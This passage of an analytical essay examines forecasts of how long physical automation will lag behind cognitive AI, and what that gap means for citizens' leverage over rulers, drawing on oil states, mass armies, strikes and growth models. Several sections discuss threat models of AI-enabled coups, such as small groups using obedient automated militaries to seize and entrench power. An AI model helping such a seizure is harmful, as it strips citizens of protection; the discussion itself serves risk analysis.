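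Besides assembling the model car, general AI must pass a harder Turing test, in which judges spend two hours trying to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text. Some of the four years may reflect that test rather than the model car. Assembling one model car is also much closer to building the first capable robot than to putting 100 million robots to work.

Even if the car were the only difference, a difference between medians is not the median gap. Take three invented futures that are equally likely:

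| Future | Cognitive milestone | Physical milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2045 | 18 years |
| B | 2029 | 2031 | 2 years |
| C | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |
| Median of the column | 2029 | 2042 | 2 years |

The median dates for cognitive and physical automation are 13 years apart, but the median gap within a future is two years. The median cognitive date comes from future B and the median physical date from future C, so the 13-year difference compares dates from two different futures.

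Averages don't have this problem. The average dates in the table are 7.3 years apart, which is also the average gap. But averages are very sensitive to distant dates, and some forecasters think AGI may take centuries. Manifold's play-money prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Metaculus's criteria for general AI but gives an expected date, 2036, instead of a median, which may be one reason its date is later than Metaculus's.

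The two Metaculus questions also attract different forecasters. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that weakly general AI would take until after 2200, but only a 1.4% chance that general AI would. These forecasts are inconsistent, because general AI is the harder milestone and should be at least as likely to take that long. Asking directly what will be true a fixed time after AGI avoids these problems, and Metaculus has a series of 31 such questions called "Five Years After AGI".

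### Forecasts of particular robot skills

Yann Rivière, who co-wrote Epoch's production study, also wrote ten robotics questions for Epoch on Metaculus, where he forecasts under the name exmateriae. The table gives some of the answers from Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can robots on the market build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
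| When can robots on the market build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| What share of the world's high-precision reducers will Chinese firms supply at the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

These forecasts imply a very short research time. If AGI arrived in 2031, robots would be building houses the next year, as in the short set. The forecasts also fit badly with the larger AGI questions, because they imply that a robot would build a house in August 2032, two months before Metaculus expects an AI that can assemble a model car. The most likely explanations are that different people answered the questions, or that the other requirements for general AI push its date back. Only 16 people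 forecast the date for houses, so a few enthusiasts could also have moved it by years.

A $500 billion project would be large enough to change production times. It would buy 5 million robots at $100,000 each, or 50 million at $10,000 each. Spending the money on factories and parts suppliers instead could raise output well beyond that.

Forecasters on the site seem similarly optimistic about household robots. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, with a middle half from April 2029 to June 2038. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), forecasters expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. If shipments grew at a constant rate from about 16,000 in 2025 to that level, companies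 would ship about 1.4 million humanoids of every kind in those five years.

Robot production would limit job losses less than it might seem. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page, Rivière points out that eliminating the 7 million jobs in this group would take a lot of robots. If each robot replaced one worker, 7 million robots would be about one year's output at the middle of the range he and Denain consider plausible for three years after a demand shock. If each replaced six workers, as Forethought assumes, the robots needed would be about two months' output. But employers in every other occupation would want robots too.

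### Who has been right so far

People who doubted AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 underestimated progress.

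Something similar happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

These results provide little evidence about robots. They are also not independent, because much of the error comes from how unexpectedly quickly AI learned to code. But sceptics have also underestimated parts of robotics. Robots completed most of Holson's household tasks years before he expected, and humanoid shipments passed 38,000 in 2026, a level Omdia had predicted for 2030.

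Investment was another surprise. *State of AI*, a yearly report, had predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months. The prediction conflated customer demand with investor demand, but investors were willing to fund humanoids for years before knowing whether they would sell.

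Optimists have done worse on deployment. Starship's robots are still not everywhere, and Waymo took eleven years to offer its first public driverless rides. Expectations for household robots have also fallen. In Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, traders put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 67% in January 2025 and 49% by December. Some of the fall was inevitable because there was a year less to build one. If the robot had been equally likely to appear at any time, a year without it would have reduced 67% to about 60%. The rest of the fall suggests that traders had become more pessimistic.

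Forecasts about price moved the other way. In October 2025, Metaculus gave a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the chance had risen to 74% in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The two forecasts are compatible because a robot can meet that description and still be unreliable at housework. Together they suggest growing confidence that cheap robots will learn new tasks, but less confidence that they will do those tasks reliably.

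Todd's rule for AI company leaders can also roughly correct Huang's forecast. If "a few years" means three, and such promises take one to three times as long as stated, his milestone falls between 2028 and 2034. The rule comes from software, so the multiplier for machines could easily be larger.

The record therefore supports a shorter research stage than sceptics assumed, more money for production, and a longer deployment delay than optimists assumed. Faster progress in AI also makes the gap start earlier, which by itself lengthens it.

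### Observations that should change an estimate

In Epoch's review of robot abilities, which provides a baseline, Rivière and Denain found that companies already use robots commercially for tasks that involve getting around, such as delivering food in several cities, but not for most industrial and household tasks. We would therefore learn little about the gap from further progress at getting around. The table lists more informative observations and how much each might change the medium gap. The new values are again illustrative.

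| Observation | Change to the inputs | Effect on the medium gap |
|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in simulation work on real robots with little further testing | s falls from 30% to 10% | 3.8 years shorter |
| Robots become nearly as reliable at unfamiliar tasks as at practised ones | T falls from 20 to 10 years | 3.4 years shorter |
| Hands barely improve despite years of heavy investment | T rises to 30 years and s to 50% | 9 years longer |
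| Reducer makers expand faster than planned | Production falls from 6 to 5 years | 1 year shorter |
| Customers try robots but don't buy more | Deployment rises from 2 to 4 years | 2 years longer |

The first of these agrees with Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), which predicts that the speed of progress will depend on good training data and on how well engineers combine large AI models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

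The difficulty of building good robot hands could lengthen the gap between cognitive and physical automation the most. Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve over time, alongside one of how many humanoids companies make. She also asks whether $100 million would be enough to build a great hand. If it would, good hands don't exist yet because nobody has had a reason to pay for them, and AGI would give people a reason. If engineers don't know how to build a great hand at any price, more research remains than Binder assumes. Cotra would also lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

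Lee would watch the number of humanoids and their abilities, cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. Shipments have since grown very quickly, but mostly for performances and research, so they only partly meet his test. A better test would count humanoids that a customer has kept at work for a year.

Cotra and Lee would interpret some evidence differently. If factories automated quickly using specialised machines and few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people would remain essential, while Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficient AI, whichever machines were used. Her proposed count of the people AI still depends on would help settle the disagreement.

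State of AI recommends tracking deployment through contract renewals, the hours robots work, how often people intervene, and the costs of maintenance and installation. Companies usually publish videos instead. These figures for a thousand robots from one company would be better evidence than any demonstration so far.

How much an observation should change a forecast depends on how much more likely that observation is if the gap is short than if it is long. Suppose a forecaster gives the short, medium and long sets chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, for an average gap of 18.5 years. She puts the chance of robots assembling unfamiliar furniture in strangers' homes by the end of 2029 at 80% in the short set, 50% in the medium and 20% in the long. If robots do this by then, her chances for the three sets become 40%, 50% and 10%, and the average gap falls to 13.6 years. If they don't, the average rises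 to 23.5 years. Another running record by a robot would be about equally likely in all three sets, so it should leave her forecast unchanged.

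## Why the order of office, factory and force could matter

The length of the gap matters politically because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to work for them. "Rulers" here means whoever controls a state, elected or not. They have needed people for administration, for physical production, and for the police and military, or office, factory and force for short. The argument that the order of automation matters goes like this:

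1. Rulers have needed large numbers of people to administer, produce and coerce.
2. People whose work rulers need can refuse to do it. This gives them leverage, which means influence over what the rulers do.
3. AI and robots could take over this work, probably one function at a time.
4. The leverage people have at any moment therefore depends on which functions still need them.

Most office work can be done remotely, so cognitive automation could remove the need for officials. Only physical automation could remove the need for most miners, drivers and factory workers. These workers would therefore keep their leverage after officials had lost theirs, for roughly as long as physical automation lags behind cognitive automation. The use of force fits neither category neatly, because it includes both flying drones and arresting people.

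### What people can stop by refusing

Officials can stop a ruler's orders from taking effect by refusing to carry them out or, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out, by delaying. Refusal also alerts other people to the order. In 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and both the attorney general and his deputy left their posts rather than comply. The next official in line carried out the order, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned within a year.

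Workers can stop production and transport, which also cuts off much of a government's tax revenue. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The regular army would not fire on the rebels. But a general strike cut off trains, water and electricity, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

Soldiers and police can refuse to put down a protest or to join a coup. They can also overthrow the government themselves, or stand aside while others do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from.

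People's leverage in one function depends partly on whether the others are automated. Kapp might have lasted longer with machines that could threaten strikers without any risk of mutiny, but it would still have been hard to force an engineer to run a power station well. If machines handled production while people still handled coercion, rulers would most need to please soldiers. Soldiers might use that position to protect the public or to get themselves higher pay.

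### How different authors make the argument

In "Power Without People", the closing section of his article on the industrial explosion, Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He also thinks automation would change the balance of power between countries, because a country with few people and many automated factories could outgun a much more populous rival. He doesn't regard any of this as inevitable.

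Drago and Laine make a similar comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* and extend it to companies. In their account, powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they could remove those in power. Once AI brings in the money, spending on schools and welfare no longer earns a return. They think people might still earn wages for manual work while AI is limited to virtual work, until robots improve. They expect limitations in robotics to hold back the transformation of the physical world.

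In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to ask what elites gain and lose by sharing power. Landowners had much to fear from voters, who could divide up their estates. Industrialists had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner benefits from educated workers. Refusing reform was also riskier for industrialists, because urban workers could gather quickly and governments needed them for mass armies.

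Automation would reverse both changes. Elites could ignore strikes and draft resistance, and they would have more to lose from voters who lived on welfare and wanted more of the wealth. Garfinkel considers a major decline in democracy more likely than not, partly because democracy has been common for only about two of the last fifty centuries. But he warns against putting too much trust in any theory of why it spread. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) also argues that the conditions that sustained modern democracies may not last.

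Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because it was efficient and easy to control, and because rival states were adopting it. Elections might continue while voters' real influence shrank. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry instead about deliberate seizures of power. Even dictators now need many people to obey them, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to one person. Such a seizure could be sudden, while the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades.

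These works mostly address what happens once rulers no longer need people. The order of automation matters before then, in a period that could last many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots stopped improving after AI had automated office work, manual workers could keep their leverage indefinitely.

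### Evidence from oil states

Oil provides a partial test of whether rulers share power because they need people. A government with enough oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing its citizens much. If governments are accountable because they need their citizens, those with oil should be less accountable.

Many cross-country studies have found this pattern. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and judged that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. He also found that it increases some types of corruption.

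Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the method behind many of these studies in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from others in lasting ways, such as location or colonial history, any of which could explain why they stayed autocratic. Reliance on oil may also result from bad government, because a badly run country develops few other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore compiled long historical records and checked whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. In an early version of the study, they reported no association between this dependence and either the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it.

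Both findings could be right if oil became a political problem only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled much of the industry in developing countries and kept a large part of the profits, so oil did less to free rulers from relying on taxes. Researchers who reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data concluded that each side was partly right.

Evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power also doesn't show that oil would bring down a democracy. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. It now gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

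Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 per 1,000 in 1971 but was still 109 in 2010.

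Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how rulers judge threats to their survival. Oman's sultan came to power during a long rebellion, so he had good reason to buy support. His people could revolt, which gave them some leverage even though he did not depend on their taxes.

An oil state resembles a country that has automated much of its production but still needs people for force. Its ruler has to keep soldiers loyal and worry about whether they would put down an uprising. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to remove that worry. If they are right, people whose rulers had also automated force would have even less leverage than people in oil states have.

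### Evidence from mass armies

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states developed more inclusive institutions because they depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. The timing of some voting reforms fits his point about military service. Britain extended the vote to almost all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

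The Intelligence Curse gives a much older example from *Anarchy as Architect*, by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and politics. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers. Power then became less centralised, and economic inequality fell.

However, rulers have often raised mass armies without granting political rights. The Assyrian empire had large numbers of iron-armed infantry, and the Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War. Both could force people to serve. Some groups also gained rights without serving, such as the women of New Zealand, who won the vote in 1893. Causation may also partly run the other way, because a government that people support can raise an army more easily.

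For automation, the more relevant case is a government that stops needing a mass army. Britain stopped conscripting people in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. Both still needed taxpayers and professional soldiers, so these cases don't show what would happen if rulers needed nobody. But they suggest that rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them, at least for several decades.

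### Whether votes and courts would be enough

People can have influence without doing work that rulers need. Retired people produce little, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Courts can protect people who have no economic power. Someone who owns shares in an automated factory can still have money to spend on politics. Norms matter too, since a president may leave office on time only because refusing would be unthinkable.

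The usual reply is that all of these depend on people's ability to refuse. An election changes the government only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. Courts and property owners rely on the police. Pensioners are not a clear counterexample, because they have working children and most workers expect to retire one day. Kulveit and colleagues add that welfare could make the problem worse. If the state distributed most of the income from AI, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

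This reply shows that institutions need someone or something to carry out their decisions, but not that it has to be a person with leverage. A machine could also refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends designing AI systems that will not help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that nobody directs enough of it to seize power alone. But it expects resistance, because military leaders may not trust a machine to judge which orders are illegal.

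Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions change slowly, but they expect incentives to outweigh that inertia in the long run. Norway's experience suggests that this may take a very long time where institutions are already strong. The argument from need is therefore most worrying for countries with weak courts and elections, and for any country that automates force before deciding whose orders the machines should follow.

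### Why force has a separate timetable

Force could be automated before factories are, because people can already do some kinds of coercion remotely. AI could watch cameras and read messages as soon as it could do office work. Armed drones are also flown remotely, and industry already makes drones by the million, so automating this kind of force mostly means replacing the operator. Armies already have a reason to do that, because an enemy can jam the link between operator and drone.

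Drones also avoid several delays that hold back other robots. A drone that flies only once doesn't need joints that last for years. A government at war doesn't need each machine to pay for itself, and it can waive its own safety rules. A ruler who doesn't mind killing bystanders can accept errors that would keep a robot out of a hospital.

Much of what police and occupying armies do is far harder to automate. They search houses, guard prisoners and arrest people who struggle, and a drone can't handcuff anyone. Arresting someone without injuring them may be harder for a robot than most factory work, because the person moves unpredictably and tries to get away. Opponents will also look for ways to confuse the machines. And somebody has to repair and load the drones, because robots are worst at that kind of irregular manual work.

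These requirements suggest a rough order:

| Work | What machines would need | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cameras and messages | Data and computing | With office work |
| Attacking people and vehicles | Drones and AI that can control them | With office work or soon after |
| Repairing and loading weapons | Dexterity in awkward places | With the last factory and maintenance work |
| Searching, arresting and guarding people | Strong robots that are safe around people | After most factory work |

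Soldiers could lose much of their leverage long before machines did all of this. Suppose that machines do a share *a* of the work an operation requires, and that a share *q* of the soldiers who would otherwise do it would obey the order. The ruler then has enough soldiers if

q ≥ 1 − a.

Suppose only 20% of soldiers would obey an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. An army without machines couldn't carry out the order, but if machines did 80% of the work, the obedient 20% would be enough. This assumes that the ruler can tell who will obey, which AI surveillance would make easier, and that the other soldiers don't intervene.

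Soldiers often stay out of coups, and Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when the rest of the army did not intervene. It gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops removed the president in 1967. It concludes that military AI could make coups much more likely even if most of the army were still human.

Controlling a hostile population for years takes much more than seizing a capital does. It requires searches, arrests and guards in every town, and people who keep the economy running. While factories still depended on human workers, a ruler could therefore have enough machines to take power but too few to police those workers without human help.

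## Testing the order against a short, a medium and a long gap

The order of automation can matter only if people or rulers have time to act between one step and the next. The test below is illustrative and comes from no published work. By this test, the order matters if the gap between cognitive and physical automation lasts longer than at least one of two periods:

- the time citizens need to turn the leverage they still have into lasting protection
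- the time a ruler needs to exploit leverage that people have already lost

If the gap is shorter than both, machines take over the next function before anyone can use the difference, and people end up in the same position whichever function was automated first.

### How long protection takes

Elections are citizens' quickest regular chance to act. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four, while a British parliament can last five. If a country holds elections exactly every five years and a three-year gap starts at a random point in the cycle, there is a 40% chance that the gap contains no election. An election only changes who governs, so lasting protection also needs rules that the next government can't easily undo.

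Such rules take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the first bans applied almost four years later, in February 2025. Lawmakers have since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating the act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not cover.

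Political rights can take longer still. The Belgian Workers' Party began campaigning for universal male suffrage in 1885. In April 1893, eight years into the campaign, parliament rejected the demand and the party called a general strike. Within about a week, parliament gave almost every man over 25 a vote, although some men with property or education got two or three. Men got equal votes only in 1919, 34 years after the campaign began, following two more general strikes and a world war.

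AI might make all of this harder. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson warns that AI could compress decades of technological development into years and that democratic institutions may struggle to keep up. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* raises a similar doubt about 30% annual growth combined with double-digit unemployment.

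Parliaments can move quickly in an emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it in March 2020. But that law mostly gave the government more power, as emergency laws usually do, so it is weak evidence that a parliament could protect citizens from the government just as fast.

### How fast a ruler could act

Published estimates of how fast someone could seize power with AI are mostly qualitative. According to Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, a very small group or even one person could stage an AI-enabled coup, including in an established democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a frontier company could build an automated military from scratch "very rapidly". A long gap would delay that route because it relies on automated factories, but taking control of an army that a government has already automated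 requires no new factories.

The same paper explains how a seizure of power could become permanent. A regime has trouble keeping human supporters loyal for decades, but it could copy its values into AI systems unchanged, much as religions have preserved their scriptures.

The Nazi takeover of Germany gives a rough estimate of how long the human version takes. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. By the end of March, parliament had given his cabinet the power to make laws without it, and by mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party. Hitler still depended on officials, police and soldiers who could have refused his orders. A determined ruler who depended on fewer of them would probably not need more time, so the comparison below allows up to two years.

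The answer is very different if nobody is trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence that could take decades, and on their account even a ten-year gap might close before much changes.

| Period | Length | Shorter than a 3-year gap? | Shorter than a 10-year gap? | Shorter than a 30-year gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate seizure of power | up to 2 years | yes | yes | yes |
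| One electoral term | 2 to 5 years | in some countries | yes | yes |
| Major AI law | 4 to 7 years | no | yes | yes |
| Belgian workers' first votes | 8 years | no | yes | yes |
| Belgian men's equal votes | 34 years | no | no | no |

The order can therefore matter even with a three-year gap, because a ruler could act in that time. Citizens would find this harder, since three years is too short for most of the protections in the table.

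### When machines take over force in year 5

The table makes citizens' position look better than it would be, because it leaves out when machines take over the use of force. Suppose AI automates office work in year 0 and factory work 3, 10 or 30 years later. Suppose also that by year 5, machines can do enough of the work of police and soldiers that a ruler no longer has to worry about them refusing orders. In reality, machines would take over this work gradually.

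| Gap | Rulers need workers and soldiers | Rulers need only one group | Rulers need neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | years 0 to 3 | soldiers, years 3 to 5 | from year 5 |
| 10 years | years 0 to 5 | workers, years 5 to 10 | from year 10 |
| 30 years | years 0 to 5 | workers, years 5 to 30 | from year 30 |

The order depends on the length of the gap. Machines take over the factory before force if the gap is 3 years, but force before the factory if it is 10 or 30 years.

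A longer gap helps most in year 5, when a ruler can first use violence without anyone's consent. Workers can still stop production by striking at that point if the gap is 10 or 30 years, but not if it is three, because machines already run production by then.

But the ruler needs both groups for only five years, whether the gap is 10 years or 30. That gives people enough time for an election but not for a process as slow as the AI Act or the Belgian campaign. After that, workers have to rely on strikes alone while machines enforce the ruler's orders.

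How much a strike would then achieve is uncertain. In 1893, troops and civic guards killed several Belgian strikers, and parliament still gave way. Machines could guard every plant, identify the organisers from their messages and escort replacements to work, but they couldn't do the strikers' jobs. A technician forced back to work could do the job badly, but if an AI were directing him, the cameras it used to help him would also show when he was doing it badly on purpose.

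### When machines take over force in year 20

Force could also take much longer to automate, since arresting and guarding people are hard for robots. The table repeats the example with year 20 instead of year 5.

| Gap | Rulers need workers and soldiers | Rulers need only one group | Rulers need neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | years 0 to 3 | soldiers, years 3 to 20 | from year 20 |
| 10 years | years 0 to 10 | soldiers, years 10 to 20 | from year 20 |
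| 30 years | years 0 to 20 | workers, years 20 to 30 | from year 30 |

The factory now comes first with a gap of 10 years as well as 3. It comes first whenever the gap is shorter than the time until machines take over the use of force.

The gap also matters more to citizens than in the first example. Extending it from 3 years to 10 gives them seven more years in which rulers need both groups, which is enough time for a law like the AI Act or a first success like the Belgians'. But the longer gap doesn't change when people lose their last leverage, which soldiers hold until year 20 in either case.

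A ruler's dependence on soldiers for 10 or 17 years probably would not protect everyone else. Soldiers have unemployed relatives and might refuse to fire on them. But many soldiers serve for only a few years, so the ruler would have time to replace most of the army with people chosen for loyalty. Once machines did the production, the ruler could also pay them well.

### Does a short gap make the order irrelevant?

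The case for ignoring the order is strongest when the gap is short. If machines take over everything within five years, people lose all their leverage at almost the same time, and it hardly matters whether officials or miners lose theirs first. Anyone who wanted to protect citizens would do better to work on the rules that apply once everything is automated than on the order.

This is right unless someone takes an irreversible step during the gap. A government that dismisses its officials in year 0 could in principle rehire them in year 2. An automated army that obeys one person would be much harder to take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives less violent examples, such as a leading country or company securing scarce minerals, covering parts of the high seas with solar farms, or using temporary influence to shape international rules in its favour. Steps like these could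 decide who holds power after the gap closes, and a short gap leaves courts and voters little time to reverse them.

Citizens can also start protecting themselves before year 0, which weakens the case for focusing on the gap at all. If AI automates office work in 2045 and factories three years later, people have until 2048. If it automates office work in 2029 and factories ten years later, they have only until 2039, despite the longer gap. But few electorates act against a threat they haven't seen yet, and a long gap gives them warning because millions of unemployed office workers would make the danger to everyone else obvious.

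### When office workers crowd into manual jobs

A long gap might protect manual workers only partly. Rulers and firms would need them for decades after AI had automated office work, but displaced office workers would look for manual jobs too, and Forethought guesses that they could double the manual workforce.

That would mean about one potential replacement for every existing manual worker. Suppose that a plant can keep running with a share *m* of its normal workforce, that a share *q* goes on strike, and that the owner can find replacements equal to a share *r*. The plant keeps running if

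1 − q + r ≥ m.

If a plant needs 70% of its workers to run and 90% strike, the owner has to replace 60% of the workforce. Most owners would find that very hard today. If there were one displaced office worker for every manual worker, the owner would need six in ten of those office workers to be willing and able to take the job.

In 1981, some 13,000 air traffic controllers in the United States went on strike illegally. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept most flights running with supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work. These replacements already knew the job, and training enough new controllers took years. A former accountant guided by an AI through an earpiece might be useful much sooner, at least in jobs where the hard part is knowing what to do. Workers in jobs that depend on strength, balance or manual skill would face less of this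 competition.

Forethought is unsure what would happen to wages. They might rise because physical work had become the bottleneck, but that is less clear if the supply of workers grows a lot. Wages might also become more equal, since people who all follow an AI's instructions are easier to substitute for each other. That would help the least skilled workers and hurt a skilled group that now gets its way by threatening to stop work.

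The strongest objection comes from Binder's account of the boom, in which factories and builders compete for every available worker. If displaced office workers have all found manual jobs, none are available to replace strikers. A strike would also do more damage, because each lost week would delay the next round of factories.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much equipment firms have. If they have enough tools and buildings to employ everyone who wants manual work, crowding barely weakens strikes. But if the number of workers doubles and the number of machines stays the same, many workers will be idle and strikers will be easy to replace. This surplus of workers seems more likely in the first year or two, before new factories open, and again towards the end, when robots have taken most of the jobs. Workers' bargaining power would then be greatest in the middle of a long gap, while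 a three-year gap might close before their power recovered from the initial crowding.

### Thousands of people or millions

How many workers a ruler still needs could matter more than how long he needs any. A small group can stop production if its work is essential, and it can organise more easily than a large one, but it is also far cheaper to buy off. Paying a thousand indispensable technicians $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, which many governments could afford. Paying ten million workers that much would cost $10 trillion, about a third of annual US output. A ruler who needs ten million people has to offer something cheaper that reaches all of them, such as hospitals, rights or a share in decisions.

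Coercion works the same way. Guards can watch a thousand people closely and hold their families hostage, but a ruler who tried this with ten million would need an enormous police force. Machines would make such a force cheaper, so the number of people a ruler could control this way would rise over time.

Ajeya Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still depends on would therefore be useful to political forecasters too. As an invented example, suppose a country needs 50 million workers in year 0, the number falls by the same percentage every year, and the gap ends when only 10,000 are needed.

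| Gap | Workers needed falls below 1 million | Workers still needed in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | after 1.4 years | fewer than 10,000 |
| 10 years | after 4.6 years | about 700,000 |
| 30 years | after 13.8 years | about 12 million |

With the ten-year gap, a ruler who automates force in year 5 faces only about 700,000 workers who can still strike. Everyone else has already lost the ability to stop anything. With the 30-year gap, he faces 12 million who can still strike. The two cases looked identical in year 5 when we considered only whether he needed any workers. The larger number of workers who can strike is a better reason to hope for a long gap than the extra years themselves.

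The number of workers may not fall by a constant percentage. Timothy B. Lee expects the last human tasks to be scattered across mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles. If he is right, the number would fall quickly at first and then stay in the millions for a long time, and mass leverage would last for most of the gap.

### What a head start is worth

Rulers also have to worry about other states, and fast growth makes a small head start much more valuable. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. If the lead is *h* years and output doubles every *D* years, the leader's advantage is

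2^(h / D).

| Doubling time | Output of a country two years ahead |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 times its rival's |
| 2 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |

At the pace of recent decades, being two years ahead means having about 5% more output. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the reverse calculation in their podcast, where having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output. But a bigger economy isn't always more advanced. Germany's economy is several times the size of the Netherlands', yet a Dutch company makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines.

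If both countries double every year, the leader stays four times as large. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the lead widens. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Take a leader whose output is 1 and a rival whose output is 0.8. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, it is 3.5 times the rival's size, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold, 26 times. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

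Forethought lists several reasons why the real world might not work like this. Other countries could trade among themselves and overtake a leader with a quarter of world output. No country makes everything it needs, and one that stopped trading might have to reinvent chipmaking machines before it could make more chips. The most convincing objection is that followers can copy what leaders invent. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

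A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI systems had replaced the staff who know them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument about leaks is stronger for software than for robots, because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

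Rivalry could change the order of automation as well as who wins. A government that fears falling behind will want autonomous weapons as soon as they work, which brings forward the year when machines take over the use of force. It will also be reluctant to slow its factories to protect workers' rights if each year of delay halves its relative output.

### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that authoritarian countries may have an advantage once AI progress depends on expanding industry. While progress comes from better software, power lies with whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, which favours the United States. When progress also requires mines, power stations and chip factories, countries such as China and Saudi Arabia become more important, because they are willing and able to build quickly. *Preparing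 for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that authoritarian governments might ignore environmental rules and keep savings higher, which could shift power away from democracies, "perhaps decisively".

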